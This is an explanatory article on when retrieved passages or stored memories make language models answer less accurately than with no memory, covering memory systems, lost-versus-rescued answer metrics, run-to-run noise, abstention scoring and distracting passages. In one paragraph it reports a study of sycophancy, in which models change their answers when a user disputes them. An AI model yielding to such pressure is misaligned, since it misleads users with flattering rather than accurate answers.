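# When retrieved context hurts: cases where adding memories makes a language model less accurate than having none

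## How stored text reaches a language model, and what it is compared with

Many systems built on language models give the model stored text along with the user's question. The text may be passages from a company's documents, facts an assistant saved from earlier chats, or lessons a coding agent wrote down after a previous task. This usually improves the answers, but on some questions the model answers wrongly with the stored text when it would have answered correctly without it.

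A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. It includes many general facts, but nothing that happened after training and almost nothing about the user's private life. Anything else has to arrive in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, which includes instructions, the question, and anything the developer has added. The context window limits the prompt's length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes windows growing from 128,000 tokens to a million. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, and a chat feels continuous because software resends the earlier turns.

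Retrieved context is stored text that a system selects and adds to the prompt along with the question. The model's weights don't change, so the stored text can help or hurt only through the prompt.

### Fetching passages from documents

The older technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a document collection when it receives a question and uses them to answer. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version in unusual detail, with long chat histories as the collection.

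First the software splits the text. Theirs merges short conversation turns into chunks of about 1,024 characters, carries the last turn of one chunk over into the next, and puts the date of the session at the head of each. Then an embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question q arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the software scores each chunk c by the angle between the two vectors:

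similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

He and colleagues also run a keyword search, because embeddings can miss exact names and numbers. A reranker, another small model that scores each candidate against the question, sorts the combined list. The top k chunks go into the prompt, and the model that reads them and writes the answer is called the reader. In one of their set-ups, k was 10, and those chunks made up about 2% of a history of roughly 106,000 tokens.

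A similarity score measures how closely a chunk resembles the question, which is only a proxy for how useful the chunk is in answering it. Unless the designer sets a minimum score, the system adds the k highest-scoring chunks to the prompt even when none of them is relevant.

### What a memory system adds

A memory system has to write the text it later retrieves, whereas a document collection usually exists before anyone asks about it. The system extracts statements from the model's earlier conversations or tasks, stores them, and updates them when something changes. For a new question, it retrieves some of them and inserts them in the prompt.

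*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) presents Engram, a system for chat assistants that illustrates the stages. Extraction turns a remark about a job into a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "user, works at, Tencent". Engram stores the triple with a pointer to its source conversation and the dates between which it holds. If the user later mentions a move to Moonshot AI, the update step marks the Tencent entry as ended and links the new entry to it, without deleting anything. To answer a question, Engram combines embedding similarity, keyword matching, links between entries and recency into one ranking, then assembles a prompt of about 9,600 tokens from the extracted facts, some summaries and a few pieces of raw conversation.

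Each stage can fail on its own. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for assistants with long-term memory, scores capture, update and recall separately. Most of the difficulty lay in getting the right memories to the model. Models that received them answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly, but with the full pipeline running, open-weight models averaged 47.7% and proprietary ones 57.4%.

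Unlike document retrieval, a memory system can also feed a model's own earlier answers back to it. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), the harness sends each question and the model's answer to the memory system after every step, so a wrong answer can become a stored memory.

### What assistants and agents store today

ChatGPT, the most familiar case, can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The feature began in April 2024 as a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mostly when a user asked for one. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the 2026 version, describes a background process that reads many conversations and keeps a running summary of them.

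Users write few of these memories themselves. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them unilaterally. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Dash judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had said, but a memory that is faithful to one conversation may not be useful for the next question.

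Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, also store experience. He et al. tested several forms of stored experience on programming, tool use, household tasks in a text-based simulation and web shopping. The simplest method pastes in the full records of the two most similar past tasks. Mem^p condenses past records into step-by-step workflows. ReasoningBank extracts general strategies from both successes and failures. SkillPro maintains a pool of skills and has the agent pick one at each step.

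### Two questions to the same assistant

Suppose an assistant has saved the note "User lives at 14 Harbour Street, Sydney", but the user has since moved to Melbourne. The user is filling in a form to redirect their post and asks the assistant for their old address.

Without memory, the model cannot know the address, so it can only ask or guess. With memory, the software embeds the question, finds that the note about an address ranks high, and inserts it into the prompt. The model then copies out 14 Harbour Street. The user no longer lives there, but that is the address the form requires.

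Next the user asks for the capital of Australia. Without memory, the model answers "Canberra" from parametric knowledge. With memory, the search runs again, and the note about Sydney may well rank first because it is the only stored text that mentions an Australian city. The system then adds the note to the prompt. The note cannot improve an answer that was already right, but it could conceivably spoil it by giving the model the wrong city.

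The first question is one that memory can rescue. On the second, memory can only leave the answer alone or lose it.

### The no-memory baseline

To find out which of these happened, one has to run the model without the note. The no-memory baseline is the same model answering the same questions with no retrieved text. Researchers also call it "no context" or "stateless", and for document retrieval "closed-book" or "no retrieval". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states the general rule in a section heading, "Remove the component and rerun the evaluation". ChatGPT users can run a similar comparison by asking the same question in an unpersonalized temporary chat, though this leaves out custom instructions and plugins as well as existing memories.

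Waseem and colleagues tested three models on 40 shopping tasks, with no memory and with each of three memory systems, Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext. Each task was a chain of six purchases in which later choices may depend on earlier ones. The task background, prompt structure and scoring were the same in every condition. Without memory, the models saw only the background and the current question. Averaged over the models, the share of steps completed rose from 0.238 without memory to 0.316 with Mem0, 0.311 with Hindsight and 0.261 with Acontext. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gain with Acontext is statistically significant.

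The average hides differences between models. Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.178 to 0.343 but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.229 without it and 0.228 with it. Someone choosing Mem0 for Gemini could not have learned this without the stateless runs. A ranking also always has a top result. On the first step of each task, before the harness had written anything to the store, Acontext returned two skill descriptions that came with the software.

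"No memory" must be defined carefully, because an agent without a memory system may still have its earlier conversation in the context window. *AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for spacecraft agents, compared an agent called Pi with and without the memory system Mem0. Mem0 added 4.43 points while the session's history was still in the prompt, and 54.61 points after a restart cleared that history.

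The choice of questions matters just as much. On LongMemEval-S, a widely used set of 500 questions about long chat histories, He and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 17.6% with no context, 84.0% with the full history and 90.0% with their two-round version of plain retrieval (they ran this model on a sample of 100 questions). Two smaller models scored 9.0% without context. These low scores are expected, because the questions ask about things the user said. But such a test can reveal little harm from added context, because the model has few right answers to lose. An assistant in daily use also gets questions like the one about Canberra.

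### Comparisons that take its place

Many papers on memory report something other than the no-memory baseline. One common choice is the full conversation history. Jiang and colleagues propose it as a test of whether a benchmark needs memory at all, and define the gap as

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history in the prompt.

Wang uses the same comparison. Engram answered 83.6% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly, against 73.2% for the same model given the whole history, using about an eighth of the tokens. That is a good argument for using Engram instead of pasting in the whole history. The comparison can't show how either kind of text affects answers to questions that need neither, and Wang didn't test the model without stored text.

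The other common comparison is with a rival product. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.60% on LongMemEval, ahead of Mastra at 94.87% and Zep at 71.20%. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announcement compares the company's 2026 memory with its own 2024 and 2025 versions. He and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the systems they tested and five other influential papers. Excluding one system that is itself a form of retrieval, only three of the papers reported even a plain retrieval baseline. The others mainly compared their systems with other memory systems.

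These two comparisons can give different results. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), StateMem scored highest among the memory systems on LongMemEval when the reader was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 0.656 against 0.594 for Mem0. This was slightly below the 0.666 that the same reader scored with the full history.

More to the point, a system can win such contests and still be worse than nothing. He and colleagues had an agent built on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, shop for products on WebShop, a simulated online store:

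| What the agent received | WebShop score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 45.9 |
| Mem^p | 44.5 |
| SkillPro | 42.5 |
| G-Memory | 39.5 |
| Plain retrieval of past tasks | 38.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 34.3 |

For this model and this task, the best choice is to switch memory off. The no-memory result in the top row is only 1.4 points above Mem^p, which may be noise, but its 11.6-point lead over ReasoningBank is harder to attribute to noise. A paper that left out the top row could present Mem^p as the clear winner, six points ahead of plain retrieval. Mem^p did help on the household tasks, where it raised the same model's success rate from 52.2% to 76.1%.

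A new memory system can outperform both a rival system and the full history and still make a model less accurate than it is with no stored text. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone, 50 with its full history, 52 with a rival memory system and 55 with the new one. With the new system, it answers five fewer questions correctly than it does alone. Comparing the new system only with the other two doesn't show this loss, because all three supply stored text and any harm they share cancels out of the difference.

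### Why designers expected help, or at worst nothing

It was reasonable to expect memory to help. A model cannot know a user's old address or last week's decision about a codebase on its own, but it can usually use such a fact if the prompt contains it. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks showed external memory can improve factual recall and long-context understanding. OpenAI gives the example of a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. ChatGPT produces a generic shopping list without memory, but with memory it names the user's camera and housing and recommends a trigger that fits. OpenAI chose this example to present its own product, but few people would prefer the generic list.

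The belief that memory does nothing at worst rests on more than optimism. Jiang and colleagues write down what ideal retrieval would do. In simplified form, it picks from the memory store M the set of entries r that makes the answer most useful:

r* = the r ⊆ M with the highest expected usefulness of the answer, given the question and r.

The subsets of M include the empty set, so a system that solved this problem exactly could insert nothing whenever that was best, and would never do worse, in expectation, than the no-memory baseline. OpenAI's help page describes a similar policy, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context "when it is likely to improve a response". Real systems, however, approximate the ideal with similarity search and rerankers, and a search that always returns the k nearest entries never returns the empty set.

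The remaining hope is that the reader will ignore text it does not need. Wang argues that a short retrieved slice beats the full history because irrelevant turns make the model less accurate. This argument for memory systems also implies that irrelevant memories should do some damage. Wang's own results leave room for doubt, though. A variant of Engram that put the extracted facts in front of the entire history scored 83.4%, practically the same as the short version, which suggests that the facts produced the gain and that the extra text did little harm once they were there. How well a reader ignores unneeded text has to be tested by experiment, with the no-memory baseline as the control.

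## What counts as harm: lost answers, rescued answers and the net effect

Suppose the assistant answers "Canberra" with memory switched off and "Sydney" when the software adds the Harbour Street note to the prompt. The note has harmed that answer relative to the no-memory baseline.

Running every question both ways sorts the questions into four groups:

| | Right with retrieved text | Wrong with retrieved text |
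|---|---|---|
| Right without it | kept answer | lost answer |
| Wrong without it | rescued answer | still wrong |

Let n be the number of questions, K the number the model gets right without retrieved text, L the number of lost answers and R the number of rescued ones. Then:

rate of lost answers = L / K

net effect = (R − L) / n

The net effect is the same as accuracy with retrieved text minus accuracy without it, because kept answers count equally in both.

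This way of counting comes from work on software updates. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) traces it to Yan and colleagues, who in 2021 used "negative flip" for an example that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. *RAGFlip* counts flips when a developer swaps one search method for another. On 3,452 questions, moving from keyword search to an embedding model raised the number with a relevant passage in the top ten results from 1,600 to 2,959. The new method found relevant passages for 1,422 questions where the old one had failed, and failed on 63 where the old one had succeeded.

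Those 63 are 3.9% of the questions originally answered correctly and 1.8% of all questions. Studies differ in which figure they report. In *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 25,870 questions from what it had learned in training, then revised each answer after reading five retrieved passages. With embedding search, revision corrected wrong answers to 9.32% of all questions and made correct answers wrong for 3.05%. The model had initially answered 47.38% correctly, so it lost about 6.4% of its correct answers.

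### What the net effect leaves out

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues give an example of why the net effect isn't enough. One system corrects 3% of answers and spoils none, while another corrects 13% and spoils 10%. Both gain three percentage points, but only the second could improve much by working out when to ignore the retrieved text.

The second gain is also much less certain. In the notation above, Irankhah and Arif's formula for the variance of R − L is

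n [ R/n + L/n − ((R − L)/n)² ]

If adding memories rescues 30 answers and loses none on a 1,000-question test, the net gain is 30 ± 11 questions at 95% confidence. Rescuing 130 and losing 100 gives the same net gain, but the margin of error grows to ± 30, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

Real results can look like the second case. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also had the model answer from the passages without seeing its earlier answer. Accuracy rose from 47.38% to 49.12%, a net gain of 1.7 points. A trained selector that picked one of the two answers for each question reached 57.08%, so the retrieved text must have rescued at least 9.7% of the questions. Since the net gain was only 1.7 points, it must also have lost at least 8.0%, about one in six of the questions the model had originally answered correctly.

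### The No-Degradation Rate

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, write down what a model that never lost an answer would do. Given a question q and retrieved text c, it would return the correct answer a* whenever c contains it, and otherwise answer as if c were absent:

p(a | q, c) = certainty on a* if c contains a*, and p(a | q) if it does not.

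Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measure how close real models come. Their No-Degradation Rate (NDR) is the share of comparisons in which the answer with retrieved documents scores at least as well as the answer without them:

NDR = (1/Z) Σ 1[ f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0) ]

f(q, k, o) is the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) is the score with no documents. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all questions, document counts and orders, and Z is the number of terms in it.

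The test used 1,891 questions from five datasets, with two retrievers, six document counts from 5 to 100 and three document orders. All eleven models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5, scored above 75% on the NDR and on two related measures, which track the effect of changing the number or order of documents. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly good, given earlier tests in which researchers planted misleading text.

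A high NDR doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept most of the answers it knew. When answers are simply right or wrong, a comparison fails only if an answer is lost, so the NDR equals 1 − L/n. Every question the model couldn't answer without retrieved context counts as a success. A model that knows 20% of the answers and loses half of them still scores 90%, and one that is always wrong scores 100%. Cao and colleagues saw this problem and added a version that multiplies the average of the three measures by accuracy. Dividing L by K instead of n deals with the problem more directly.

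The measures fell sharply on WixQA, a set of customer-support questions that need long answers, probably in part because of the scoring. Cao and colleagues graded these answers by how many word pairs they shared with a reference answer, so even the slightest drop in overlap counts as degradation. If retrieval had no effect on such a graded score, random variation would still lower it about half the time, and the NDR would be near 50%.

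### Pandey's split between known and unknown questions

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, counts lost and rescued answers separately. The study covers five small models: SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Half of the 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, a set of single-fact questions people typed into Google, and half come from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

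Pandey first ran each model without retrieved text and labeled each question "known" for that model if it answered correctly and "unknown" otherwise. Each model then answered again with passages from a collection covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. In the ordinary condition, an embedding search chose the passages. In what Pandey calls the oracle condition, the top passage always contained the answer string. The main results use only the 756 questions for which such a passage existed. This comparison did not include Llama.

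| Model | Known questions | Known answers lost: ordinary / guaranteed | Unknown answers rescued: ordinary / guaranteed | Net effect in points: ordinary / guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | −1.3 / −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0% | 64.0% / 57.0% | 4.6% / 10.0% | −1.6 / +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6% | 53.6% / 45.6% | 6.2% / 12.8% | −1.9 / +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5% | 51.2% / 41.6% | 8.0% / 14.6% | −3.0 / +4.2 |

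The smallest model knew only 11 of the matched questions, so its row means little. To get the net effect, Pandey weights each rate by the share of questions it applies to. For the 7B model with ordinary retrieval:

gained: 0.815 × 8.0 = 6.5 points

lost: 0.185 × 51.2 = 9.5 points

net effect: 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

With guaranteed passages, the gain is 0.815 × 14.6 = 11.9 points and the loss is 0.185 × 41.6 = 7.7 points, so the net effect is +4.2 points. The same formula gives the positive figures for the 1.5B and 3B models.

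Pandey concludes that small models are bad at using what they retrieve and that better search won't fix this. The evidence supports the point about use, since the 7B model failed on 85% of the questions it didn't already know even when given a passage guaranteed to contain the answer. But search quality determined whether retrieval helped or hurt overall. The embedding search placed an answer-bearing passage in its top five for only 16.3% of the questions, and replacing it with a perfect search changed the net effect from −3.0 to +4.2.

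The net effect also depends on the share of questions the model can already answer. If g is the rescue rate on unknown questions and d is the loss rate on known ones, retrieval improves accuracy as long as the known share is below g / (g + d). For the 7B model, that threshold is 13.5% with ordinary retrieval and 26% with guaranteed passages. At the same rates, a set of questions the model couldn't answer without retrieval would show a gain of 8 points and no lost answers, so results by question category can differ greatly from the average.

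Pandey also tested whether the standard prompt caused the drop in accuracy, since it told the model to answer from the provided context. On 200 questions, the 3B model scored 19.5% without retrieval and 12.0% with that prompt. It scored 12.5% with a prompt that allowed it to fall back on its own knowledge, and 9.0% with one that appended the passages as reference material. Even on questions where the passages contained the answer, the model scored 27.1% with the standard prompt and 37.1% without passages. Pandey ran the full comparison on only one model, so it doesn't show how a larger model would respond to permission to ignore the context.

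### How far Pandey's numbers carry

Four of the models ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits, which can reduce quality. To check whether compression explained the harm, Pandey also tested the Llama model at 16-bit precision on 200 questions from Natural Questions. Its score still fell, from 24.0% without retrieval to 17.5% with embedding search. So compression isn't the whole explanation, although this check didn't separate known from unknown questions or include passages guaranteed to contain the answer.

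A bigger worry is that Pandey scored answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference after removing capitals, articles and punctuation. One of the listed failures is the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908." If a model says "Canberra" without retrieved text and writes a sentence like this with it, the test counts a lost answer even though the user still gets the right one. Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions with guaranteed passages from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey doesn't give the corrected loss rate for known questions, but it would presumably be lower.

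When the 7B model was given passages guaranteed to contain the answer, 24% of its failures were refusals, in which it answered that it couldn't tell. Under the definitions above, a refusal that replaces a right answer counts as a lost answer, but it does less damage than a confident wrong answer.

Much larger models can behave quite differently. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested commercial retrieval products on 1,000 short factual questions. GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% correctly on its own and 94.8% with OpenAI's retrieval product. Lost answers can therefore make up at most 5.2% of all questions, or 18% of those the model answered correctly on its own. The document collection contained the answer to 982 of the questions, so this test is closer to Pandey's guaranteed condition than to the ordinary one. Pandey's loss rates come from small models with a poor retriever,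 though the formula applies to any model.

### How chance produces lost answers

Pandey used a single run to decide which questions the model knew, which creates a selection effect. A model whose answers vary will get some questions right by luck, and it will miss some of those on the next attempt, with or without added memory.

A model might always answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, answer another 200 correctly half the time, and never answer the other 500 correctly. In one run without memory, it will get about 400 right, and these will be marked as known. In a second run, also without memory, it will get the same 300 right but miss about 50 of the other 100. About 12.5% of the known answers would then count as "lost", even though nothing changed between the runs.

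Meanwhile the model gets about 50 of the other coin-flip questions right this time. These look like rescued answers. Accuracy is 400 out of 1,000 in both runs, so the net effect is zero, as it should be. In general, if pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i, two identical set-ups will show a rate of lost answers of

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

on average, while their expected net effect is always zero. Chance widens the error bars on the net effect but doesn't bias it.

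The same selection can make a proposed remedy look better than it is. Cao and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would gain 8 points, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 15, if extra documents never made an answer worse. They calculate this by keeping the best answer from several document counts and orders. Asking the same question many times and keeping the best reply would produce some of that gain.

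The size of the effect depends on the model and the settings. Most evaluations set the temperature, which controls randomness in choosing words, to zero. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 3,380 questions. Restarting the software changed the grade on 1.4% of them, and sending the same requests in a different order changed 1.7%. These changes come from rounding. The server processes requests in batches, and the last digits of a calculation depend on what else is in the batch. Sometimes that changes one word, which then changes the rest of the answer. On MATH500, a set of problems with long solutions, the rate was around 6%. Software routines that remove the dependence on batching brought it to zero but reduced speed by about 4%.

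Hosted models vary more. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of fourteen models and found different grades in 221 of 4,116 cases, or 5.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Using a language model as the grader adds some noise too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older GPT models reversed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts when they judged the same answers repeatedly at temperature zero.

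Compared with these figures, a loss rate of 51.2% looks far too large to be mostly chance if Pandey's models ran at temperature zero. If they sampled their answers, chance could explain much more of it. A second run without retrieval would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance.

### Running the baseline more than once

The simplest correction is to repeat the no-memory run as a control. If the model loses 80 of the 400 known answers in the example when given memory, and 50 in a second run without it, then about 30 losses are due to memory, which is 7.5% rather than the raw 20%.

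Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this kind of control to study how eleven leading models react when a user disputes their answer. They replayed each conversation once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted, then took the difference in how often the answer changed. When they started from an answer the model rarely gave, most of the changes were returns to its usual answer and had little to do with the objection.

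Another option is to count a question as known only if the model gets it right several times in a row. In the example, 350 questions would pass with two right answers, and the model would get 25 of them (7.1%) wrong on a third run. After five right answers, the false loss rate is about 1%. But this excludes questions the model is unsure about, which may be the ones retrieved text affects most. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model was close to undecided than on ones where it always gave the same answer. Their questions were moral judgements and the pressure came from a user, so this is only weak evidence about stored text.

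A better approach is to keep every question and estimate the chance of a right answer with memory and without it. Harm is then a drop in that chance when memory is added, and researchers don't need to decide what the model "knows". *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) made this kind of comparison between two versions of a Llama model, sampling ten answers per question from each. Single runs at temperature zero had flagged 329 questions as changed, but 25% of these showed no reliable change over the ten samples. The single runs also missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. If memory lowers the chance of a right answer from 95% to 60%, the harm is real, but one run with memory and one without will often both give the right answer.

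Repeated runs make a single model's score only slightly more precise. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, calculate that repetition could narrow the confidence interval on their coding test by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in the test. Repetition helps more when comparing a model with and without memory. Both runs use the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels, and what remains is largely variation between runs, which averaging reduces. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a test of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by about 11 points before an ordinary comparison can tell them apart. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

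Rane recommends at least three baseline runs to separate real flips from noise. With only two, the noise estimate was so unreliable that a test for harmful changes rejected a set-up in which nothing had changed. Zhou and Wen find two or three runs sufficient to measure the variation. Three runs without memory and three with it seem a sensible minimum.

### When the model declines to answer

So far, "wrong" has meant any response that isn't correct, including an abstention. Retrieved text often changes whether a model answers at all, and it can make the model either more or less likely to answer.

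*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models abstained less when they had retrieved text. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports the opposite in a small test where the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model said "San Francisco 49ers" without context and "Not enough information" with it. Accuracy was about six points higher without context than with the retrieved passages, and eight right answers were lost. The run without context had to use a different instruction, so the prompt may explain much of the difference.

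Plain accuracy gives a refusal and a falsehood the same score, zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, because any guess with some chance of being right beats it. The usual alternative subtracts k points for each error and gives nothing for abstaining:

score = share right − k × share wrong

A model that thinks it has probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if p is at least k/(k + 1). With k = 1 that is 50%. Do Rosario and colleagues use k = 4, which sets the bar at 80%. The change in score when retrieved text alters the response is then:

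| Without retrieved text | Right with it | Abstains with it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | −1 | −(1 + k) |
| Abstains | +1 | 0 | −k |
| Wrong | +(1 + k) | +k | 0 |

An outdated address shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 100 users have moved house and each asks the assistant one question about their address. The model abstains every time without memory, and gives every user their old address with it. Forty users wanted the old address, perhaps for a form to redirect their post, and sixty wanted the new one, so accuracy rises from 0% to 40%. No correct answers are lost, because the model gave none without memory, and the NDR is 100%. But if each error loses one point, the total score falls from 0 to 40 − 60 = −20. With k = 4, it falls to −200. Memory lowers this assistant's score for any penalty above two-thirds of a point.

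Penalties for wrong answers don't always count against retrieval. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without documents was wrong on about 55% of questions and scored −1.93 with k = 4. The same model with OpenAI's retrieval product scored +0.86. The penalty also changed the ranking of the retrieval products. Google's product answered more questions correctly than OpenAI's, 96.8% against 94.8%, but it declined only 0.2% of questions and scored lower, at +0.79.

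Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for the vendor of one of the products, counted even correct answers as errors on the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the document collection. Google's product attempted 53 of its 54 trials on these questions and was right in 33. A company that wants replies drawn strictly from its own documents may well count those 33 as failures, but the same rule would penalise a general assistant for correctly naming the capital of Australia when the documents don't mention it.

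## Retrieved text that does not contain the answer

A search that always returns ten passages will often return some that don't contain the answer. Studies of these distractors tend not to separate three problems: text about another subject, text about the right subject that lacks the answer, and the extra length of any added text.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, use the question "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", about a spaceship in the *Star Wars* films. The answer is Lando Calrissian, who lost it to Solo in a card game, and one Wikipedia passage about the ship contains this fact. Several other things could end up in the prompt:

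- a passage on another subject, such as a list of Android versions
- a passage on the right subject without the answer, such as one that mentions the ship's changes of ownership but not Calrissian
- the right passage followed by thousands of blank spaces, which add length and nothing else

The passage about changes of ownership closely resembles the question, so a search engine is much more likely to return it than the one about Android.

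### Distractors on the right subject

In an early study, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school maths problems, and the accuracy of the best models of the time dropped sharply. Accuracy improved when they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, or when they told the model to ignore irrelevant information. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, ran a similar test on artificial problems in which they could control the distractors exactly. The distractors led models to choose wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

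Researchers planted the irrelevant text in those experiments. Cuconasu and colleagues instead tested passages that a real search engine had ranked highly, using 10,000 questions people had typed into Google. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 56.4% correctly when the prompt contained only the right passage. Adding one on-topic distractor in front of that passage lowered the score to 42.8%, and adding four lowered it to 38.0%. With the right passage in the middle of eighteen distractors, the score was 18.0%.

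With no passages, however, Llama 2 scored 11.2%, so even the worst of these prompts helped on average. Across the four models and all the arrangements of distractors, only one result fell below the no-passage baseline. MPT, another 7-billion-parameter model, scored 10.0% with the right passage among eight distractors and 12.1% with no passages. But every prompt in this experiment included the right passage. When a search misses it, the retrieved text corrects few wrong answers to offset the errors it causes.

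### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give each distractor a score. They show the model a question q and one passage p that lacks the answer, and instruct it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

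The score takes little compute because the probability can be read from the model without generating a reply. Amiraz and colleagues considered comparing the model's answers with and without the passage, which would have measured harm more directly but requires assumptions about what the model already knows. But under their score, a model also counts as distracted if it ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge, so they use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

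The most distracting passages came from the top of the search results. Adding a reranker, which is supposed to improve the results, made the distractors in the top five positions even more distracting. Cuconasu and colleagues had seen something similar when they switched to a search model trained to tell right passages from near misses. With one distractor from this model, Llama 2 scored 40.7% instead of 42.8%.

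The likely reason is that a good search engine discards passages that are obviously wrong, so the wrong ones that remain are those that look most like an answer. A passage that misleads the reranker can also mislead the reader. Better search can still help overall because it also finds the right passage more often. The distracting effect doesn't include this benefit, since it is calculated only for passages that lack the answer. In Pandey's experiments, perfect search turned a net loss into a net gain.

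Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of several types. Passages that only discussed a related subject had the least effect. The most distracting type, on average, offered a wrong answer along with a disclaimer. For example, one question asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the generated passage mentioned a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and called that belief incorrect. The 3-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though the right passage was also in the prompt. Distractors seem to do more damage when they include something the model could give as an answer.

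The most distracting passages were largely the same across models, but the size of the effect varied. The passage about the song scored 1.00 for Falcon 3 and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

To test whether the scores predicted wrong answers, Amiraz and colleagues put a distractor next to the right passage. Distractors that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Those that scored above 0.8 lowered it by between 5.9 points (for the 70-billion-parameter Llama) and 11.5 points (for a small Qwen model).

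The damage is probably worse when the right passage is missing. Given five passages without the answer, Llama 3.1 8B answered 12.8% of the Google questions correctly. After fine-tuning on 800 other questions with highly distracting passages, it answered 32.0% correctly. Those examples can hardly have taught the model the test answers, so it presumably already knew many of them but failed to give them. Some of those failures may have been refusals.

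All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), Google's announcement of a search product, reports a more recent result. On 824 questions that require several searches, the product answered 90.1% correctly when Google added three unrelated document collections, almost the same as without them. But one component first chooses which collection to search, so the answering model may have received little of the distracting text. The result shows that a system can keep distractors out of the prompt, but not how accurately the model answers when they are included.

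### Sufficient and insufficient context

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

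The plausible answer does not have to be true. The Harbour Street note is sufficient context for "Where do I live?", even though the user has moved. This makes the definition useful in a working system, where the right answer is not available to check the context against.

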